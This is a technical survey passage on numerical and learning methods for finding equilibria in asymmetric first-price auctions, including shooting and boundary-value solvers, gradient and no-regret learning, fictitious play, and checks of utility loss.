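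Bisection on the top bid relies on the ordering result from the uniqueness proof. Of two solutions, the one with the higher top bid has smaller margins at every bid they share. If the guess is too high, the margin therefore reaches zero too early, and if it is too low, the margin is still positive at the end, so the result shows which way to adjust the guess. Without the ordering, bisection could still find a solution, but it might discard another one along the way.

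*Numerical Analysis of Asymmetric First Price Auctions* (Marshall, Meurer and colleagues, 1994) uses a method of this kind to study collusion. Bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and k of them form a coalition that submits one bid based on its highest value, which has the distribution vᵏ. When four of five bidders collude against the fifth, the top bid must lie between 1/2 and 4/5, and the computed value is 0.63737587. The seller's expected revenue is 0.506, compared with 0.667 when nobody colludes.

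Getting six to eight correct digits took ten to twenty runs of the program. A "coalition" of one bidder against four others is the symmetric auction, whose top bid is 4/5, and the program returned 0.80000000. For a coalition of two against a single bidder, the results were precise enough to convince the researchers that the top bid was 37/64 before they had a formula for it.

They had no uniqueness theorem for a coalition facing several independent bidders, so they searched the relevant interval and found only one top bid that worked. Lebrun's later theorem confirms this, since vᵏ is strictly log-concave. They suggested using such searches to study existence and uniqueness in other auctions. If no equilibrium existed, they expected the search to cycle between two guesses, each satisfying the lower boundary condition for only one bidder. However, such a search can only count solutions that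 meet the boundary conditions the user has chosen.

### Why small errors grow near the bottom

Integrating from the bottom would avoid guessing the top bid, but Marshall and colleagues found that their program then always followed a straight line. This line satisfies the equations and the lower boundary condition, but the two bidders reach their highest values at different bids, so it is not the equilibrium. In the uniform example, the line is the earlier solution in which both bidders bid half their value. Near zero, it is so close to the correct solution that the program follows it instead.

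Integrating downwards has the opposite problem, because nearby solutions spread apart. In the uniform example, if the guessed top bid is too high by δ, the solution breaks down at a bid of √(1.5δ). Getting ten times closer to zero therefore requires a guess that is a hundred times more accurate.

Fibich and Gavish (2011), in *Numerical simulations of asymmetric first-price auctions*, show that this instability is inherent in backward shooting, that a better method of integration cannot remove it, and that it gets worse with more bidders. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) cites earlier work showing that it arises even with identical bidders, where we can calculate its size. For n bidders with values uniform on [0,1], the solutions of the first-order condition are

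b = ((n − 1)/n)v + δ/vⁿ⁻¹,

where δ is the error in the top bid. If δ is positive, the margin v − b reaches zero at a bid of (nδ)^(1/n). The table shows where this happens when the guess is too high by one millionth.

| Number of bidders | True top bid | Bid at which the run breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.316 |

With ten bidders, even an error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, causes a breakdown at a bid of about 0.03.

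In this example, the probability that all n values lie below the point of breakdown is nδ, or one in 100,000 with ten bidders and an error of one millionth, so a seller who only wants to predict revenue can ignore such cases. They do matter to a researcher who wants to know how bidders with low values behave or where winning bids start. Wang, Shen and Zuo, in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions*, tested continuous backward shooting on an auction whose lowest winning bid is 0.08. The run ended early and gave about 0.12, although they found that the method usually finds the top bid accurately.

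Fibich and Gavish's 2012 paper, *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions—A Dynamical-Systems Approach*, explains the instability geometrically. After a change of variables, the lower endpoint becomes a saddle point, which solutions approach along some directions and leave along others. A downward run must approach this point along exactly the right direction, and any error carries the solution away from it. An upward run can work if its starting direction is chosen as well as its starting point. In the uniform example, one picks among the infinitely many solutions that start at zero, adjusting the choice until both bidders reach their highest values at the same bid. The paper uses this idea to build a stable forward method for distributions of the form vᵏ.

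### Remedies

Marshall and colleagues kept backward shooting but solved for the ratio of value to bid. Value and bid both go to zero at the bottom, but their ratio approaches a known number. When a coalition of four faces a single bidder, the ratio approaches 2 for the coalition and 1.25 for the single bidder. The program divides the bid range into 10,000 intervals and approximates the ratios on each by a fifth-order polynomial, calculating the derivatives from exact formulas. It stops when the ratios at the bottom are close enough to their known limits. This was more stable than working with the values themselves, but the stopping rule still needed fine-tuning very close to zero. Penn State offers a later program by Gayle and Richard, *Asymmetric Auctions Software*, which handles both auctions and procurement.

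Fibich and Gavish's 2011 paper replaces shooting with a boundary-value method, which removes the unknown top bid from the problem. With two bidders, let b(v) be bidder 1's bid at value v, and let k(v) be the value at which bidder 2 makes the same bid. The first-order conditions become

b′(v) = (F₁′(v)/F₁(v)) × (k − b)

k′(v) = (F₁′(v)/F₁(v)) × (F₂(k)/F₂′(k)) × (k − b)/(v − b).

The variable v now runs over bidder 1's support, whose endpoints we know. In the uniform example, b and k are both 0 at v = 0, and k is 1 at v = 1/2. The program starts with a rough guess for b and k over the whole interval and improves it repeatedly until both curves satisfy the equations everywhere. Since it imposes the conditions at both ends throughout, an error at the top cannot grow on the way down. The top bid is the value of b at the upper end.

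Fibich and Gavish report that the method is stable for any number of bidders. In *Codes for asymmetric first-price auctions*, Gavish provides programs for two and three bidders and states that users can set the accuracy as high as the computer allows. The programs also handle distributions that cross more than once, so that neither bidder is stronger throughout.

Other researchers have since adapted the approach. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (2021) converts a procurement into an equivalent auction, solves it with Fibich and Gavish's method and converts the solution back to the procurement. *Optimising football transfer strategy under budget constraints* (2026) also treats the equations as a boundary-value problem, because forward integration was unstable. It solves for the values at every point on a grid of bids at once.

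Another option is to approximate each inverse bid function by a single polynomial, choosing the coefficients and the top bid together so that the first-order conditions hold as closely as possible at selected bids. Hubbard, Kirkegaard and Paarsch (2013), in *Using Economic Theory to Guide Numerical Analysis*, combine this with properties that the bid functions must have in theory. Bajari had used the algorithms in the 2001 paper to compare competitive and collusive bidding. Hubbard and Paarsch (2012), in *On the Numerical Solution of Equilibria in Auction Models with Asymmetries*, survey the methods and compare their speed and accuracy.

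*Numerical Solution of Asymmetric Auctions* (2021) avoids the differential equations. Its algorithm allows only finitely many bids, finds the values at which bidders are indifferent between them, and then makes the grid of bids finer. The paper proves that the results converge to the equilibrium if the top bid is known, so the method still requires finding that bid.

### When bidders have different top bids

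With three or more bidders, these methods need a further check, because bidders with different highest values may have different maximum bids. In *Asymmetric Auctions with More Than Two Bidders*, Hubbard and Kirkegaard (2015) study auctions with a strong and a weak group of bidders, and call this difference bid bifurcation. In their first example, three strong bidders have values uniform on [0, 1] and two weak bidders have values uniform on [0, 0.75].

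Suppose all five had the same top bid, b. From the first-order conditions for several bidders, the slope of a weak bidder's inverse bid function at b has the same sign as

3/(1 − b) − 2/(0.75 − b).

This is negative if b is between 0.25 and 0.75, which would mean that weak bidders with higher values bid less. A common top bid therefore cannot exceed 0.25. But the three strong bidders would bid up to 2/3 even if the weak bidders did not take part, so there is no common top bid. Hubbard and Kirkegaard's formulas give 0.628 as the weak bidders' highest bid. A strong bidder with a value of 0.811 also bids 0.628. Strong bidders with higher values compete only with one another and bid up to 0.724.

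The program has to find the two top bids and the value at which a strong bidder matches the weak group's top bid, but it only has to search for the weak group's top bid, b. Hubbard and Kirkegaard prove that the slope above must be exactly zero at b, which determines the matching strong value. In the example, that value is (2.25 − b)/2. Above b, the auction is symmetric among the strong bidders, so the equation can be solved with a formula that gives their top bid.

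They find out which case applies by running the equations downwards once from the highest common top bid that the slope condition allows, which is 0.25 in the example. If the run breaks down, the starting point was too high, so the bidders share a top bid below it. If it doesn't break down, the true bids go higher and the groups have different top bids. This applies the ordering result again, and the instability makes a breakdown easy to detect. With three strong and two weak bidders and uniform values, they varied the weak group's highest value in steps of 0.0005, and the test gave the right answer every time.

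If we assume a common top bid in the example, the solver usually fails to converge, so the user at least knows something is wrong. Hubbard and Kirkegaard also show an approximate solution obtained under this assumption, in which expected revenue is 0.254 instead of the correct 0.596. A second-price auction would bring in 0.595, so a seller relying on the wrong solution would conclude that a first-price auction earns less than half as much, when it earns slightly more. In the wrong solution, strong bidders also bid less than they would without the weak bidders, which cannot be right, because the weak bidders add competition.

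Bidders do not have to be very different to have different top bids. With two strong bidders, one weak bidder, and uniform values starting at zero, the strong and weak bidders' top bids differ once the strong bidders' highest value is more than 23.61% above the weak bidder's. With three strong and two weak bidders, the threshold is 8.11%. If the weak bidders' values in the example went up to 0.95 instead of 0.75, all five bidders would have the same top bid, about 0.784.

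A seller can also cause bidders to have different top bids by giving some of them a discount. A bidder who pays only a fraction r of a winning bid behaves like one whose values are all divided by r. If five bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and three receive an 8% discount, those three bidders' values are in effect 8.7% higher, which is enough to produce different top bids. A researcher who uses a solver to study discounts could therefore start from an auction where it is correct to assume a common top bid, then make that assumption false by changing the discount.

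In Hubbard and Kirkegaard's model, each bidder's bids still fill an interval. A bidder's range of bids can have gaps when the bidder's possible values do, as in the earlier four-bidder example with discrete values. Hubbard and Kirkegaard think their method could extend to more than two groups by repeating the argument, but leave the details to future work.

### One auction with three lower boundaries

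A solver also needs the correct condition at the lower end, where an error can be harder to notice. In Kaplan and Zamir's auction, bidder 1's values lie on [0,5] and bidder 2's on [6,7]. If we set the lowest winning bid at m, then at that bid bidder 1 has value m and bidder 2 has value 6.

We guess a top bid t, start with values of 5 and 7, and run the equations downwards until bidder 1's margin is zero. By the identity used earlier to find the top bid, this happens at a bid of

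3 + √(6t − 26)

if t is between 13/3 and 5. Bidder 2's value is exactly 6 at that point, so every such guess produces a solution that satisfies the lower boundary condition for some m. Whether the program accepts it depends on the m that the user has entered.

| Guess for the top bid | Bid at which the run ends | Boundary set at 3 | Boundary set at 4 | Boundary set at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30 | Passes 3 with margin left | Too low | Too low | Too low |
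| 13/3 | 3 | Accept | Too low | Too low |
| 4.40 | 3.63 | Too high | Too low | Too low |
| 4.50 | 4 | Too high | Accept | Too low |
| 4.75 | 4.58 | Too high | Too high | Too low |
| 5.00 | 5 | Too high | Too high | Accept |

For each boundary, the ordering holds and exactly one guess is right, so the search converges normally. When the boundary is 5, the range of winning bids shrinks to a single point. The three accepted solutions are the winning bids in Kaplan and Zamir's three equilibria. Repeating the search from different guesses would find only one of these equilibria, because changing the guess doesn't change the boundary.

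A boundary-value method behaves the same way, since m is one of the conditions it imposes. *Optimising football transfer strategy under budget constraints* accepts a solution if the inverse bid functions never decrease, and the solutions for 3 and 4 would both pass.

A boundary below 3 causes a visible failure. With the boundary at 2, every guess below 13/3 passes 2 with margin left, and every other guess ends at 3 or above, so the search converges to 13/3 without ever meeting the condition.

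The usual way to choose m is to use the formula for the lowest winning bid from the uniqueness proof, as Hubbard and Kirkegaard do. Here the formula gives m = 3, under the assumption that bidder 1 never overbids. Calculating m this way is safer than reading it off a computed solution, because a solution computed from a guess only 0.0001 too high ends at 3.02 instead of 3. Even in the exact solution, bidder 2 bids below 3.3 only about 0.1% of the time, so a plot would barely show where the winning bids begin.

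The solver also leaves out all bids below the boundary, although these bids determine whether its answer is an equilibrium. With the boundary at 4 and no minimum bid, the answer is an equilibrium only if bidder 1's losing bids are high enough to keep bidder 2 from bidding below 4. The solver gives the same output whether or not they are.

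## Learning algorithms in auctions with one equilibrium and with several

A learning algorithm needs only a simulation of the auction, whereas the solvers in the previous section need the first-order conditions and a boundary for the winning bids. Each simulated bidder starts with a bid function and keeps adjusting it towards bids that earn more, until the bids settle. The same program can therefore handle auctions whose equations nobody has derived. But if there are several equilibria, the result may depend on the starting bids and on how the bidders adjust. Even if there is only one, the bids may never settle.

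### How gradient learning works

Take the symmetric benchmark with two values uniform on [0,1]. The rival bids half their value, and the other bidder bids a fraction s of theirs. For s up to 1/2, this bidder's expected payoff is

2s(1 − s)/3,

which rises until s = 1/2. A bidder at s = 0.4 should therefore bid more.

A program cannot learn what to bid from the slope of the payoff in individual auctions. The slope is −1 when the bidder wins, because a slightly higher bid only raises the price it pays, and zero when the bidder loses, because a slightly higher bid would almost always still lose. The average slope is therefore always negative, and bidders who followed it would keep lowering their bids until they all bid zero.

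Neural pseudogradient ascent avoids this problem by comparing average payoffs over many auctions. Bichler, Heidekrüger and Kohring adapted it to asymmetric bidders in *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* (2023). Each bidder has a separate small neural network that turns a value into a bid. Every round has four steps:

1. Draw a large batch of values for all the bidders.
2. Make P copies of each bidder's network and add random noise to the parameters of each copy.
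3. Let each copy play the whole batch against the rivals' current networks, and record its average payoff.
4. Move the bidder's parameters a small step in the direction (1/(σ²P)) Σ φₚεₚ, where φₚ is the average payoff of copy p, εₚ is its noise and σ² is the variance of the noise.

In the benchmark, a copy that bids 0.41 of its value earns 0.1613 on average, and a copy that bids 0.39 earns 0.1586. The first copy has more weight in the sum, so the bidder bids higher next.

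The researchers used 64 noisy copies per bidder and batches of 262,144 auctions. For a single item, 2,000 rounds required 68 billion simulated auctions and took about ten minutes on one graphics card. The networks can produce bids above the bidder's value but not negative bids.

### A test with one equilibrium

Kohring's (2024) dissertation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Computation of Market Equilibria*, reprints the 2023 paper. Its first test is the auction with values uniform on [0, 1/2] and [0, 1], which has only one equilibrium whether or not bidders may overbid.

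The researchers measured the error by playing each learned bid function against the rival's exact equilibrium bids and comparing its payoff with the equilibrium payoff. Over ten runs, the strong bidder earned on average 0.24% less than in equilibrium and the weak bidder 0.74% less. Against the rival's learned bids, a best response would have earned the strong bidder an estimated 1.8% more and the weak bidder 5.5% more.

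They also tried two beta distributions on [0,1], with means of 0.4 and 0.6, for which no equilibrium formula is known. The estimated losses compared with a best response were 2.4% for the strong bidder and 3.5% for the weak one. As in the uniform example, the weak bidder learned to bid more aggressively.

### A test on Kaplan and Zamir's auction

The same paper tests Kaplan and Zamir's auction with all amounts divided by ten, so that the values lie on [0, 0.5] and [0.6, 0.7]. All the bidders started by bidding their values, and according to Kohring, their bids approached the second equilibrium. Measured against the exact bids of that equilibrium, the strong bidder's loss averaged 0.8% and the weak bidder's 16.9%. The standard deviation of the weak bidder's loss was 23.1 percentage points, so some runs ended much further from the equilibrium than others.

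The weak bidder loses a larger percentage of their payoff than the strong bidder but a smaller amount, because the weak bidder earns very little in equilibrium. In Kaplan and Zamir's original units, the weak bidder's expected payoff is 1/30, so a 16.9% loss is about 0.006. The strong bidder's expected payoff is 2.03, so a 0.8% loss is about 0.016.

According to the dissertation, the weak bidder overbids in equilibria 1 and 2, but in the 2011 draft by Kaplan and Zamir this happens in equilibria 2 and 3. The learning results still seem to refer to the draft's second equilibrium, because Kohring writes that only about a fifth of the weak bidder's sampled values matter for learning. In the second equilibrium, this bidder wins only with values in the top fifth of the range. In the first they can win with values in the top two fifths, and in the third they never win.

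The dissertation also says that there are three equilibria, but Kaplan and Zamir's three are examples from a continuum. The strong bidder's measured loss would have been about 8% if they had learned the bids of the first equilibrium, and 26% if they had learned those of the third. The reported loss is 0.8%, which fits the second equilibrium much better. In that equilibrium, the lowest winning bid is 4 in the original units. A lowest winning bid slightly above or below 4 would give almost the same loss, so different runs may have ended at different equilibria in the continuum.

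### Why losing bids give almost no feedback

In the second equilibrium, the weak bidder always loses when its value is below 4. If noise changes one of these losing bids from 3.2 to 3.3, the bidder still loses and earns nothing, so the algorithm does not favor either bid. But it lowers bids just below 4 a little, because noise can lift them above 4, where they sometimes win at a loss.

The strong bidder bids at least 4 only because of these losing bids, so the weak bidder gets no feedback on most of the bids that determine which equilibrium is possible.

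Kohring does not explain why the runs approached the second equilibrium. The structure of the network may be one reason, because changing its bids at high values also changes its bids at low values. Near the second equilibrium, the weak bidder learns to bid v/2 + 2 at values above 4. Suppose the network extends this line to all lower values. A bid of b by the strong bidder then wins with probability (2b − 4)/5 for any b between 2 and 4.5. The strong bidder's best response is still v/2 + 1, so these two lines form an equilibrium with the same outcome as the second one.

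The reported distances fit this explanation. In the original units, the root-mean-square difference between the weak bidder's learned bids and Kaplan and Zamir's averaged 0.54. The difference would be 0.52 for the straight line, and 1.55 if the weak bidder had kept bidding truthfully at values below 4. The weak bidder must therefore have learned to overbid, although the exact shape of its bids can't be determined from a single average.

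Simultaneous online dual averaging, the method in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), has no such link between high and low values. It uses finite lists of values and bids, and stores the probability of each combination in a table. Each round, it updates the table using the gradients from all previous rounds. The paper introduces the method with a symmetric two-bidder auction. If the method started from truthful bids in Kaplan and Zamir's auction, the weak bidder's low bids should stay roughly truthful for lack of feedback. The strong bidder could then gain by bidding less than 4, which should lead towards the first equilibrium. Running the method on this auction would test whether the network caused the overbidding.

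The starting bids can also determine the outcome, because an algorithm that follows exact gradients stays at an equilibrium if it starts there. All ten of Kohring's runs started from truthful bids, so they do not show how many equilibria in the family the algorithm could reach from other starting points.

### A procurement auction with many equilibria

Kohring's split-award test also has a continuum of equilibria, but here both bidders get plenty of feedback. Two suppliers compete for a contract that the buyer can give to one of them or split equally. Each supplier names a price for the whole contract and a price for half, and the buyer chooses the cheapest option. The whole contract costs a supplier between 1.0 and 1.4, and half costs 30% as much, so splitting the work is efficient.

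In one equilibrium, the suppliers compete for the whole contract and one wins it. In the others, both ask the same price p for half, whatever their costs, and set their prices for the whole contract high enough that the buyer splits it. A supplier whose cost for the whole contract is c earns p − 0.3c from half of it. It could instead bid just below 2p for the whole contract and earn almost 2p − c. Even at the lowest cost, 1.0, this is no more profitable than supplying half if p is at most 0.7. When p is 0.7, the average profit is 0.34.

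Every run ended close to this equilibrium, the best one for the suppliers. They earned 0.384 on average, more than they would in the equilibrium itself. If they always split the contract, the price must have been about 0.744. A supplier with a cost below about 1.06 would then gain by undercutting, but costs this low occur only 16% of the time and the gain is at most 0.044. This fits the reported average utility loss of less than 2%.

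However, learning algorithms do not always reach the equilibrium that is most profitable for the bidders. In Kaplan and Zamir's auction, both bidders would have earned more in the first equilibrium than in the second.

### Why one equilibrium does not guarantee convergence

The usual proofs that gradient learning converges rely on one of two conditions. Let g(β) be the gradient when the bidders use the bid functions β. It gives, for each bidder and value, the rate at which the expected payoff changes as the bid rises. Monotonicity requires

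(g(β) − g(γ)) · (β − γ) ≤ 0

for any two sets of bid functions β and γ, where the dot means multiplying value by value, averaging over the values and adding up over the bidders. Two groups of learners who start with different bids then never move further apart. Strict monotonicity also implies that there is only one equilibrium, so an auction with several cannot satisfy it.

The Minty condition is weaker and only involves the equilibrium β*:

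g(β) · (β − β*) ≤ 0 for every β.

If it holds, following the gradient never increases the mean squared distance to the equilibrium.

*On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2024) proves that neither first-price nor second-price auctions are monotone, even with identical bidders. Of the two, only the second-price auction satisfies the Minty condition. These results also appear in the conference paper *Beyond Monotonicity* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues).

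Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, give a simple example of the failure for procurement. In the equivalent first-price auction, two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and both currently bid

0.8v for values up to 1/2, and 0.3 + 0.2v for higher values.

The equilibrium bid is v/2, so both bid too much at every value between 0 and 1. For two uniform values, the gradient is

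−v + (v − b(v))/b′(v).

The first term is the cost of paying more when winning, and the second is the benefit of winning more often. At a value of 0.9, the current bid of 0.48 is already above the equilibrium bid of 0.45. But many of the rival's bids are close together here, so a small increase beats many more of them. The gradient is −0.9 + 0.42/0.2 = 1.2, which pushes the bid even higher. At values below 1/2, the gradient pushes bids down towards the equilibrium. The upward push has the greater effect on the mean squared distance, so this distance grows at first.

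Learning may still succeed when these conditions fail. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues also prove that if gradient learning settles on a bid function that rises steadily with value, that function is the equilibrium. The result covers only symmetric auctions, and it does not guarantee that the bids will settle.

### A proof for identical bidders

The 2026 paper proves that they do settle in symmetric first-price auctions if all bidders share one bid function and update it together. Instead of the mean squared error, the proof tracks the largest error at any value. Let y(v) be the difference between the current bid and the equilibrium bid, v/2. At the value where a smooth error is largest, y′ is zero, so the current bid function has the equilibrium slope of 1/2. The gradient there is

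−v + 2(v/2 − y) = −2y,

so the largest error shrinks, even if smaller errors elsewhere grow for a while.

Learning converges from any continuous starting bid function that never decreases with value and never exceeds it, including one where everyone bids zero. Suppose two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed start from zero, and time is measured so that bids change at the rate given by the gradient. Each then bids u times their value, where u rises from 0 towards 1/2 at the rate (1 − 2u)/u, reaching 0.4 at time 0.2 and 0.49 at time 0.73.

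With two bidders and a density that is never below f, the largest error falls at least as fast as e^(−ft). With n ≥ 3 bidders, the guaranteed rate is only t^(−1/(n−2)), so with ten bidders, reducing the error bound by a factor of ten takes about 100 million times as long. Bidders with low values rarely win against many rivals, so again they get little feedback.

The theorem does not cover asymmetric bidders. When their distributions differ, each bidder needs a separate bid function, and an error in one affects the others' gradients. Bichler and colleagues also leave open what happens if identical bidders learn separately from different starting points. Their proof is for learning that adjusts the bid at each value independently, so extending it to neural networks would require another argument.

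### No-regret learning and low prices

Many learning rules satisfy a weaker guarantee called no regret. In an auction, this means a bidder's average payoff at each value ends up at least as high as the best fixed bid would have earned in hindsight. If all bidders learn this way, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which can include outcomes far from any Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

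Suppose two bidders are both known to value an item at 1, so they bid 1 in equilibrium. Suppose that in each round they instead submit identical bids, drawn at random between 0 and 0.632, with probability 0.368/(1 − b) that the bid is at most b. The average price is then only 0.264, and each bidder wins half the time and earns 0.368 on average. A bidder who switched to a fixed bid of b within this range would also earn 0.368 on average, winning with probability 0.368/(1 − b) and earning 1 − b from each win. So neither bidder regrets not making the same fixed bid in every round, although each could win every time by adding a little to every bid.

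Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, study when a first-price auction with private values has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. They consider symmetric bidders whose shared bid functions are smooth and never decrease with value. The usual equilibrium is then the only coarse correlated equilibrium if the distribution function F of values is strictly concave, meaning that higher values are less likely than lower ones.

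To see why the shape matters, suppose two bidders both bid zero whatever their values. A bidder with value v then earns v/2 on average. Compare this with winning every time at the equilibrium bid:

| Distribution on [0,1] | Equilibrium bid | Payoff from always winning at that bid | Payoff when both bid zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(v) = √v, concave | v/3 | 2v/3 | v/2 |
| F(v) = v, uniform | v/2 | v/2 | v/2 |
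| F(v) = v², convex | 2v/3 | v/3 | v/2 |

With the convex distribution, bidders would rather share the item at a price of zero than win it for certain at their equilibrium bid. Ahunbay and Bichler show that when the distribution is not concave, bidders with high values can sometimes earn more by coordinating on the same low bids. Such distributions are not unusual, since normal distributions are not concave. No-regret learning could end this way, although the result does not show that any particular algorithm would.

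The same paper proves uniqueness if bid functions must rise strictly with value, but according to the paper, no known learning algorithm enforces this. For all-pay auctions, the only further condition on the distribution is mild. All these results assume symmetric bidders.

### What gradient ascent rules out

Gradient learning can reveal some profitable changes that a comparison with fixed bids misses. Bürgermeister and colleagues use this to narrow the possible outcomes of projected gradient ascent on a grid. This method takes a gradient step in the table of bid probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid table. They prove that its long-run average play belongs to a set they call semicoarse correlated equilibria, a subset of the coarse correlated equilibria.

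They then calculated how far this set extends from the usual equilibrium in auctions with two symmetric bidders. For the convex distribution F(v) = v², the set shrinks towards the equilibrium as the grid becomes finer. It shrinks slowly when values are nearly known in advance or the distribution is very convex. This evidence is numerical, from grids with at most 31 values and bids, and no one has yet proved that the set always shrinks to a point. The definition also works for asymmetric bidders, but the calculations do not cover them. When bidders' values have different distributions, there is usually no formula for the equilibrium to compare the results with.

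*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) allows bidders to differ but assumes everyone's value is known. Values and bids are whole numbers, and each bidder bids at least 1 below their value. If the two bidders with the highest values use gradient ascent, the seller's long-run average revenue is at least the second-highest value minus 2. The other bidders may behave in any way that avoids overbidding. If the highest value exceeds the second-highest by more than 2, average revenue approaches the second-highest value and the bidder with the highest value almost always wins.

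For two bidders with values of 100, gradient ascent therefore yields average revenue of at least 98. But the example with known values of 1 shows that the no-regret condition alone would allow average revenue of roughly 26.

The proof eliminates low bids one at a time, ignoring those already eliminated. For each bid, it constructs a cubic function of the bid probabilities that would keep changing in one direction as long as the bidder kept using that bid often. Since the function is bounded, the bid's share of all rounds must fall to zero. The proof assumes that everyone faces the same known values in every round, so it does not cover private values drawn from different distributions.

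### Fictitious play and the treatment of ties

In fictitious play, each bidder chooses a best response to the average of the rival's past play. This process can fail to converge even in a very small auction. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) gives an example with two bidders, who each have a value of 1 with probability 1/3 and a value of 0 otherwise. They can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and a coin toss breaks ties.

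There is exactly one symmetric equilibrium. In it, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, and earns about 0.646 on average. But if the rival has mostly bid 0.1 when its value is 1, the best response is to bid 0.2, and if the rival has mostly bid 0.2, the best response is 0.3. Once the rival mostly bids 0.3, winning against a high-value rival costs too much, and the best response is 0.1 again.

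The average bids go through the same cycle without settling. Near the equilibrium, each trip around the cycle multiplies a small error by about six. The errors stop growing once play reaches a stable loop some distance from the equilibrium. Play that starts from a different point outside the equilibrium converges to the same loop.

Heymann shows that, for two symmetric bidders with independent values from a finite list, giving both a payoff of zero when they tie restores convergence. This rule is useful for computation, though no seller would want it. If the bid grid is fine enough, the result is in many cases an approximate equilibrium of the original auction.

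The theorem also requires bidders to bid less than their values. Without this restriction, the algorithm can get stuck at its starting bids. Suppose both bidders have a value of 1/2 and can only bid 0 or 1. If both start at 1, they tie in every round and earn zero. A bidder who switched to 0 would also earn zero, so both may keep bidding 1, twice their value, forever.

Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, tested the same idea with correlated values. In an auction with two bidders and values of 0 or 1, they compared three rules for ties: tossing a coin, giving each tied bidder a copy of the item, and giving no one a payoff. Only the last rule brought play close to the known equilibrium. With this rule, fictitious play found approximate equilibria with a small utility loss in all 20 randomly generated auctions with correlated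 values. In another example, with a continuous range of correlated values, the loss was 0.000012.

Heymann and Mertikopoulos's model allows asymmetric bidders. In one of their examples, one bidder's value is 0.2 or 0.4 and the other's is 0.6 or 0.7, so one bidder always values the item more, as in Kaplan and Zamir's auction. The program reached an approximate equilibrium in this example too. Heymann and Mertikopoulos do not prove that it always will, and they do not look for other equilibria in their experiments.

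## Checking what a search has returned

A solver or learning algorithm can stop at a set of bid functions that looks stable but is not an equilibrium. The standard test is to hold the rivals' bid functions fixed, look for a better bid for each bidder, and measure how much utility the bidder loses by not making it.

### Measuring the utility loss

Kohring estimates the loss by simulation, in four steps for each bidder:

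1. Draw a sample of the bidder's own values and a sample of the rivals' values, and turn the rivals' values into bids.
2. At each of the bidder's values, calculate the average payoff from the candidate bid and from every alternative bid on a grid.
3. Subtract the candidate bid's payoff from the highest payoff on the grid.
4. Average these differences over the sampled values, and record the largest one.

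The single-item tests used 4,096 sampled values and 1,024 alternative bids. For two bidders, that makes 34 billion combinations, half the number of auctions in the whole training run. With one item and independent private values, a program can compute the expected payoffs without evaluating every combination. The chance of winning with a bid b does not depend on the bidder's own value v, so the program can estimate it once for each b and multiply it by v − b.

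Both the average and the largest loss are worth reporting. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) explains that an average loss of exactly zero means no loss at any value, except perhaps at a set of values with zero probability. But computed losses are rarely exactly zero, and an average of 0.001 could come from a loss of 0.1 at one value in a hundred. In Kohring's test with six bidders and eight items, the average loss was about 0.004 and the largest about 0.024.

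The grid may skip the best bid, which makes the loss look too small. In a first-price auction of one item, this error is at most one grid step, by the earlier rounding argument. Sampling tends to make the loss look too large, since the highest of 1,024 noisy averages is usually too high. Testing all the bids against the same sampled rivals removes much of the noise. In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Vitor Bosshard and colleagues reduced the number of samples from 200,000 to 10,000 this way.

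The alternatives should include every bid that the auction allows, not just those the search considered. Bosshard and colleagues imagine a program that only lets bidders bid zero. It immediately finds an equilibrium with no utility loss, because bidders have no other bid to switch to. They call this the false precision problem. Their own program takes shortcuts while searching, but then checks the result against the full range of bids.

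### A bound that covers every value

Checking losses only at sampled values can miss a larger loss between them. Bosshard and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss across all values, assuming that values are independent and bounded and that payoffs are linear in value, as they are for risk-neutral bidders. The bid functions must also be step functions, so the program converts them before checking them.

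Suppose the rival's value is uniform on [0,1] and the rival bids half of it, while the bidder we are checking bids 0.3 at every value v from 0.6 to 0.7. This bid wins 60% of the time and earns 0.6(v − 0.3), which is a straight line in v. A best response would earn v²/2, which is convex and so lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. The loss from bidding 0.3 is therefore at most the gap between these two straight lines, which is largest at one end of the interval. The gap is zero at 0.6 and 0.245 − 0.24 = 0.005 at 0.7, so the loss cannot exceed 0.005 anywhere in the interval.

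The same argument holds whatever strategies the rivals use. For each fixed bid, the payoff is a straight line in v. The best-response payoff is the highest of these lines at each value, so it is convex. In eight test auctions, the upper bound was very close to the largest loss on a grid of 512 values, and with 8,192 values the two matched to machine precision.

The theorem assumes that the best-response payoffs are known exactly, but the program estimates them by sampling and local search. Fabian Pieroth and Tuomas Sandholm point out this gap in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* and give bounds that account for all the errors. Their error term shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so one more correct digit takes about 100 times as many samples. Their method also requires that bids rise neither too steeply nor too slowly with value. If a rival makes the same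 bid at many values, the chance of winning jumps at that bid. The third equilibrium of Kaplan and Zamir's auction does not meet the requirement, because bidder 2 always bids 5.

Bosshard and colleagues describe the largest loss on a grid of values as a lower bound. Kohring's 2023 paper with Bichler and Heidekrüger cites Bosshard's theorem as showing that the largest sampled loss can be an upper bound, but the theorem concerns a different calculation.

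### What a small loss proves

A small utility loss supports the claim that the candidate is nearly an equilibrium, but not the claims that it is close to an exact equilibrium or that the auction has no other equilibrium.

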